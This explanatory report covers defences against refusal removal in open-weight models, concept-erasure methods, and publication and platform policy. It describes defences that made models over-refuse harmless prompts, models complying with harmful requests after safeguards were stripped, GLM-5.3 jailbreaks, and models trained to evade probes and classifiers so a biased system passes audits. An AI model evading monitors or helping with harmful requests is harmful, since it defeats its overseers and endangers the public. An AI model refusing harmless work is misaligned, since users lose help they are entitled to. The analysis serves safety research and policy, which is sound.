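Some of the defences looked safe only because they had damaged the model. One made a small Llama model almost perfectly safe, but the model refused 86% of harmless test prompts. Another, proposed in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts later layers to use them. Truong reported modest gains in the refusal score after the edit, of 2.16 points for Llama 3 8B and 14.70 for Gemma 2 9B. In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues,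 Gemma 2 2B gave almost no harmful answers with this defence, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question.

The comparison favours INSEP in some ways. One of the five attacks is of a kind that, among the defences compared, only INSEP trains against directly, and the attacks used many of the same prompts as INSEP's training. Brugere and colleagues got similar protection with a separate set of prompts, but they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. They also left out longer refusals, DeepRefusal and decoys, so nobody has yet compared all the main approaches on equal terms.

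The studies by Xie, Muhamed and Brugere and their colleagues all exclude attacks that retrain the model. A defence can withstand every edit in a test and still fail when someone with the weights trains the model further. These methods make refusal harder to remove, which should help most against people with little skill or money.

### Erasing dangerous knowledge

If a model doesn't know how to do something dangerous, less depends on whether it refuses. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* describes Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the model's own sense of what an expert would write. Given a text about a hazardous subject, the method compares the probability of each next token when the prompt describes the writer as an expert with its probability when the writer is a novice:

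new probability ∝ old probability × (novice probability / expert probability)^η

The exponent η sets the strength. With η = 1, a token that an expert is four times as likely to write loses three quarters of its weight before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The method trains the model to match these new probabilities on hazardous text and its original probabilities on other text.

On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 32.2%, and Qwen2.5 32B's fell from 82.7% to about 33%. Both models lost about two points on MMLU, but the base version of Llama 3 8B lost nearly five. In a smaller model, linear probes found little of the erased knowledge in any layer. Accuracy also fell slightly in related subjects that the method was meant to leave unchanged.

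The ELM researchers, who tested only in English, warn that their method could create a false sense of security, because a model might retain knowledge that their tests don't detect. Later work suggests that the warning was justified. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) compares ELM with the paper's own method, PISCES, on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors stored in a model's weights into features, finds the features that promote words related to the concept, and rewrites the vectors to suppress those features.

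The researchers also retrained each edited model on text about the erased concept, after removing anything that answered the test questions. A model that had really lost the knowledge should still be unable to answer them. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's.

| | Gemma 2 2B, ELM | Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
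| Erased concept | 15.0 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| Similar subjects | 53.9 | 84.1 | 71.1 | 87.6 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 97.2 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Erased concept after retraining | 85.4 | 51.5 | 103.1 | 65.4 |

ELM had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. PISCES did better, but the models still recovered more than half of their original accuracy. The comparison may slightly understate ELM's effectiveness, because ELM used one Wikipedia article per concept here, whereas the original study used thousands of passages.

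PISCES works only when the autoencoder has a clean feature for the concept. It did well on golf and baseball but poorly on uranium, which is discouraging for removing hazardous knowledge. PISCES also edits only one type of component in each layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that earlier methods overlook knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that a model first assigns to each token, and that editing these as well makes the knowledge harder to relearn.

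Even perfect erasure of dangerous knowledge would replace only some refusals. Writing a harassing message or a racist joke takes no special knowledge, so the model would still have to refuse those requests. Erasing a dangerous subject also withholds it from people with a good reason to ask about it, such as virology students.

### Could the same methods protect bias?

If developers can make refusal hard to erase by spreading it over many dimensions, unwanted bias might become hard to erase in the same way. This is an inference, as no one seems to have tested it directly.

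Spreading alone wouldn't prevent linear guardedness, because the averages of two groups would still differ along only one line. But a fair hiring decision requires more than linear guardedness. INSEP shows that a model can learn to treat harmful and harmless requests differently even when their averages barely differ. Similar training could make a model discriminate between men and women while leaving a linear edit almost nothing to remove. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which models kept their behaviour after training reshaped their activations to evade classifiers. A company could use such training to get a biased model through an audit that relied on probes.

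The defences are less likely to accidentally make race or gender harder to erase. They change how a model represents refusal, and there is no obvious reason for them to spread out its representations of race or gender as well. However, Labunets's chemistry experiment suggests that repetitive training text might concentrate other behaviours too. If so, more varied text would make those behaviours harder to remove, including unwanted ones.

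The closest evidence concerns mistaken refusals, and it is mixed. Muhamed and colleagues could still correct these refusals with a linear edit after adding decoys, but decoys leave most of the model unchanged. Training changes far more of it, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that no post-training method they compared met all their goals, which included robust refusal and easy correction.

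## Publishing and using erasure when model weights are open

Developers can make refusal harder to remove only in models they haven't released yet. Anyone who downloaded an earlier open model still has it, and the papers on removing refusal are public. Researchers have to decide how much more to publish, and platforms and governments have to decide what people may do with the results.

### The case for publishing

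The argument that erasure research is a net aid to safety makes three claims:

- Erasure reduces bias where instructions fail.
- Removing refusal exposes weak safety training, which developers can then improve.
- Publishing the method adds little to misuse, because people could already remove refusal by retraining a model.

Experiments support the claim about bias. The edit by Karvonen and Marks nearly closed hiring gaps that anti-bias instructions had left open, but it can protect real applicants only if someone uses it in actual hiring.

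The claim about weak training is better supported. Decoys, DeepRefusal and the other defences are all designed to resist the published edit, so researchers could hardly have built them without it. The results also show that regulators can't assume an open model will keep refusing after its release, an easy mistake to make. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* described how researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Each further demonstration adds less, though. Google already calls the removal of refusal "a known technical challenge facing all open models", in a statement quoted by SQ Magazine.

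The claim about misuse matters most, since the benefits could be real and still not be worth the harm. Arditi and colleagues made it in their 2024 paper, where they acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but argued that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models", because retraining could already do the same. This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the harm that a publication adds to what would have happened anyway, rather than all the harm that people do with the method. They also warned that the risk from the models of 2024 might be low but could become significant in the near future as models improved.

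### Testing the argument against later events

They were right that people could already remove refusal. In *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, cites 2023 research in which retraining a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 cut its refusal rate to about 1%. Criminals had other options too. Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts* describes a hacking assistant that first appeared on underground forums in 2023, a year before the refusal paper.

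The method did make removal cheaper and easier. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, and they needed no examples of harmful answers. Others then automated the process. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist and now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). "Marginally" was a fair description of the paper's own effect, but it is too weak once what others built on the paper is included.

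Modified models are now common. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. A narrower count from Michigan Public, covering models modified by removing the refusal direction or in similar ways, rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026. These models now outnumber those modified by other methods.

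These numbers are hard to interpret. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, had already put the total at about 7,000 in November 2025, so the counts clearly use different definitions, and we can't use them to tell whether the total grew over the past year. Many may also be near-copies of one another that nobody uses. The growth since 2024 also doesn't show how many people would have retrained a model if the easier method hadn't existed. Open models became better and more popular over the same period, and somebody might well have automated retraining instead.

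In January 2026, Vicens reported in the Reuters story *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models, with safeguards removed in hundreds of cases. Two security companies had studied these servers for 293 days, according to Aaj News's version of the story. Modified models therefore seem to be a minority, though not a negligible one. The study couldn't have covered models running on private laptops.

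What has changed most since 2024 is the models themselves. Roughly speaking,

added harm = extra people with an unrestricted model × share of them who try to do harm × harm the model makes possible

The argument from retraining is about the first factor. If the third factor grows tenfold, so does the added harm, even if the method brings in no more people than before.

The third factor has grown, at least for cyberattacks. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that it can build a working attack on software from start to finish without human help. Stokel-Walker reports that it succeeded in 12% of attempts against known browser vulnerabilities. With its safety restrictions removed, it also complied with every harmful request in a separate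 set of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others reached similar conclusions. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

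On the other hand, many people don't need a modified model to get harmful help. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could talk the previous version, GLM-5.2, into hacking tasks. Hadley tested 27 models on terrorism-related requests, which they fully refused only 57% of the time. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose. The two modified models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing refusal made a large difference, but the ordinary models' safeguards already failed often, and removing weak safeguards can add less harm than removing strong ones.

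Hadley's team tested a similar objection, that the information is on the internet anyway, by comparing the models' answers with the results of equivalent web searches. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Most of those models still had their safeguards, so this is evidence that models can add to the danger, but not that removing refusal causes them to.

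Direct evidence of harm from modified models is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own computers and developers can't see the requests. Michigan Public mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user on a cybercrime forum who recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Hadley counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to over 70 deaths, but doesn't say how many involved modified models. People have also planned violence with ordinary chatbots.

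The 2024 argument was therefore right about what was already possible, but it has become less convincing about how easy removal is. Low stakes made a small increase in access acceptable, but the stakes are no longer low for cyberattacks.

### One download or a willing employer

The opposing argument is that erasure is easier to misuse than to use for reducing bias. To reduce bias in hiring, an employer has to use an open model, find someone who can edit its activations, and check that the edited model still picks good candidates. The applicants who would benefit can't make the employer do this. For misuse, once one person has modified a model and shared it, everyone else only has to download it.

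That difference undermines the comparison with retraining. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a gap between a determined criminal removing the safeguards alone, which was always possible, and distributing modified models to everybody. *Public Safety*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), lists easy distribution, including of altered versions, as one way open weights could increase the risk from weapons of mass destruction. The harm is also harder to undo than that of a bad edit an employer can switch off, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

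However, the number of people who must cooperate doesn't determine how much good or harm results. One maker of recruitment software could use a bias-reducing edit in a model that screens millions of applications, and lawsuits like the one against Workday give such companies a reason to try. An attacker working alone with a capable model could also hurt many people. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

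The objection also applies much more to releasing finished models and automated tools than to research on bias. Those releases save a would-be attacker the most effort and contribute little to fairness or understanding. Bolukbasi and colleagues published the projection in 2016 to make word vectors less sexist, and researchers can keep improving bias edits without releasing a model that has lost its refusals.

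### Good reasons to weaken refusal

Some people want fewer refusals so that they can get answers to harmless questions. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused such questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. These complaints are a reason to correct mistaken refusals, but not to remove refusals of harmful requests as well. The two kinds of refusal are partly separate inside the model.

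Safety testing requires removing nearly all refusals. If a model refuses to answer questions about weapons, a tester can't tell whether it could answer them. Anyone who later removes the refusals will find out, so the tester needs to know first. Fasano and colleagues needed to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards for a similar reason. But testers can do this work inside a laboratory without releasing the modified model.

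Others want to imitate attackers. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist plot. Security professionals use such models to attack their own systems before criminals do. By early September 2026, a California start-up was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed. Its customers need neither technical skill nor their own hardware. According to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, a co-founder argues that defenders can move faster if they can reproduce what attackers do. Some security companies agreed that these models are useful for advanced testing, while others preferred to retrain existing models themselves.

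The way the company sells access doesn't fit that argument well. It blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm and lets customers add further restrictions, but in September it had no robust way to check who its customers were. Wright (2026) reports in Gizmodo that in TechCrunch's tests the model agreed to help steal saved passwords and grow a dangerous pathogen. A security team might have a use for help stealing passwords, but it probably wouldn't need help growing a pathogen. In October the company launched a cheaper version and advertised that it would keep no record of customers' prompts or the model's answers. That protects customers' privacy but prevents the company from checking past conversations for signs of misuse. Gizmodo reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

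Another defence of unrestricted models is that restricting them concentrates power. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". The concern is plausible, since Yadav and colleagues found that some models refuse political requests partly because the requests are political, and a government or company could abuse that. It supports giving people control over how a model handles politics, but it is a much weaker reason to let models help people grow pathogens.

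Andy Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about what has followed from his research. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same article, reports that Arditi would like something between a model that its developer fully controls and one with almost no restrictions. It also reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks.

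### Restraint and early warning

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists malicious exploitation among the risks of research into models' internals. The most direct remedy is for researchers to publish less, but it is too late to withhold the central finding or the mathematics behind it. Researchers could still describe new findings in general terms and withhold the code, the most effective settings and the edited models, though Arditi and colleagues released their code with their paper.

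This is a drawback because other researchers need such details to check a result or test a defence. Sharing them privately with people who have a good reason to ask would preserve much of the benefit. But someone would have to judge whose reasons are good, which may disadvantage researchers outside well-known institutions.

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually warn its maker first, so that the maker can send users a fix before the details become public. This works less well for open models, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have, and those who want a model that never refuses will not install a better one. Warning the developer is more useful before a release, when the developer can still change the training or decide not to publish the weights. Casper estimates that choosing the training data more carefully can make a model about ten times harder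 to tamper with, though the best current methods resist only a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

Hadley wants developers to try to remove a powerful model's refusals themselves before publishing its weights, and to report the results. If they succeeded and the model was dangerous enough, they would restrict or cancel the release. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. The test would take little effort, since the techniques are public and the developer already has the model. Buyers and governments would also learn which open models still refuse requests after developers try to remove their refusals.

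### Platform rules

Hugging Face's content policy bans models made to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is less clear about models that answer every request, which will write malicious code if asked but may not have been made for that purpose.

In early October 2026, the platform removed one modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker reports that other models marketed in much the same way stayed up, and that the company didn't answer questions about the difference. A rule based on a model's purpose is easy to get around, because the maker can change the description and upload the same weights.

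A platform could instead test how uploaded models behave and restrict those that combine dangerous abilities with almost no refusals, while leaving weaker models alone. This would take more work and might drive some makers to sites with no rules. It would still help, because Woodward is concerned about how easily anyone can get a modified model, and a model that is harder to find reaches fewer casual users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests that platforms limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public, according to Michigan Public.

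Hadley would extend these duties to companies that run models for paying customers. These companies are better able to fulfill them than a download site, because they can check who a customer is and cut off access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, likewise groups providers of infrastructure and platforms with the developers they support.

### Controlling access to the weights

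The strongest control is not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models private and require organisations to register before using the ones that are best at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai planned to use the time to strengthen its safety controls.

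Two weeks gives defenders time to fix some flaws, but it doesn't stop people from removing the model's refusal afterward. Fasano and colleagues still got past the released model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques. Hadley notes that people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of release. Registration offers longer protection and still serves the security professionals whom the Californian company says it wants to help. Its drawback, which the tool developer complained of, is that the companies decide who gets access.

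Controls of this kind also take away much of what makes open models valuable. Hospitals and governments can run an open model on their own machines, under their own laws, without sending private data to anyone. The bias edit for hiring usually depends on open weights too. Despite his warnings, Hadley argues that open models do considerable good and that the answer is to build refusals that are harder to remove. Defense One (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's chief executive doesn't support an outright ban on open weights either, but wants mandatory safety testing for all models.

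### What US policy covers

The main US measure of 2026, an executive order of June 2, told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models before release and a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The resulting framework asks the biggest US developers to submit their models for a safety check but exempts all open-source models, according to Gizmodo. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can fix every copy of an open model only before releasing it.

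Governments do test open models outside that framework. British and American testers published an assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on July 23, 2026. Hadley reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks on software. Moonshot published the weights four days later. The US assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on September 17, more than two weeks after the Californian company began selling its modified version.

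Requiring every American developer to pass a safety test wouldn't have stopped either release, because both models are Chinese. The US government has more influence over what happens after a model is released. It could require American companies that sell access to modified models to check their customers' identities, and set rules for American platforms that distribute those models, wherever the original model came from.
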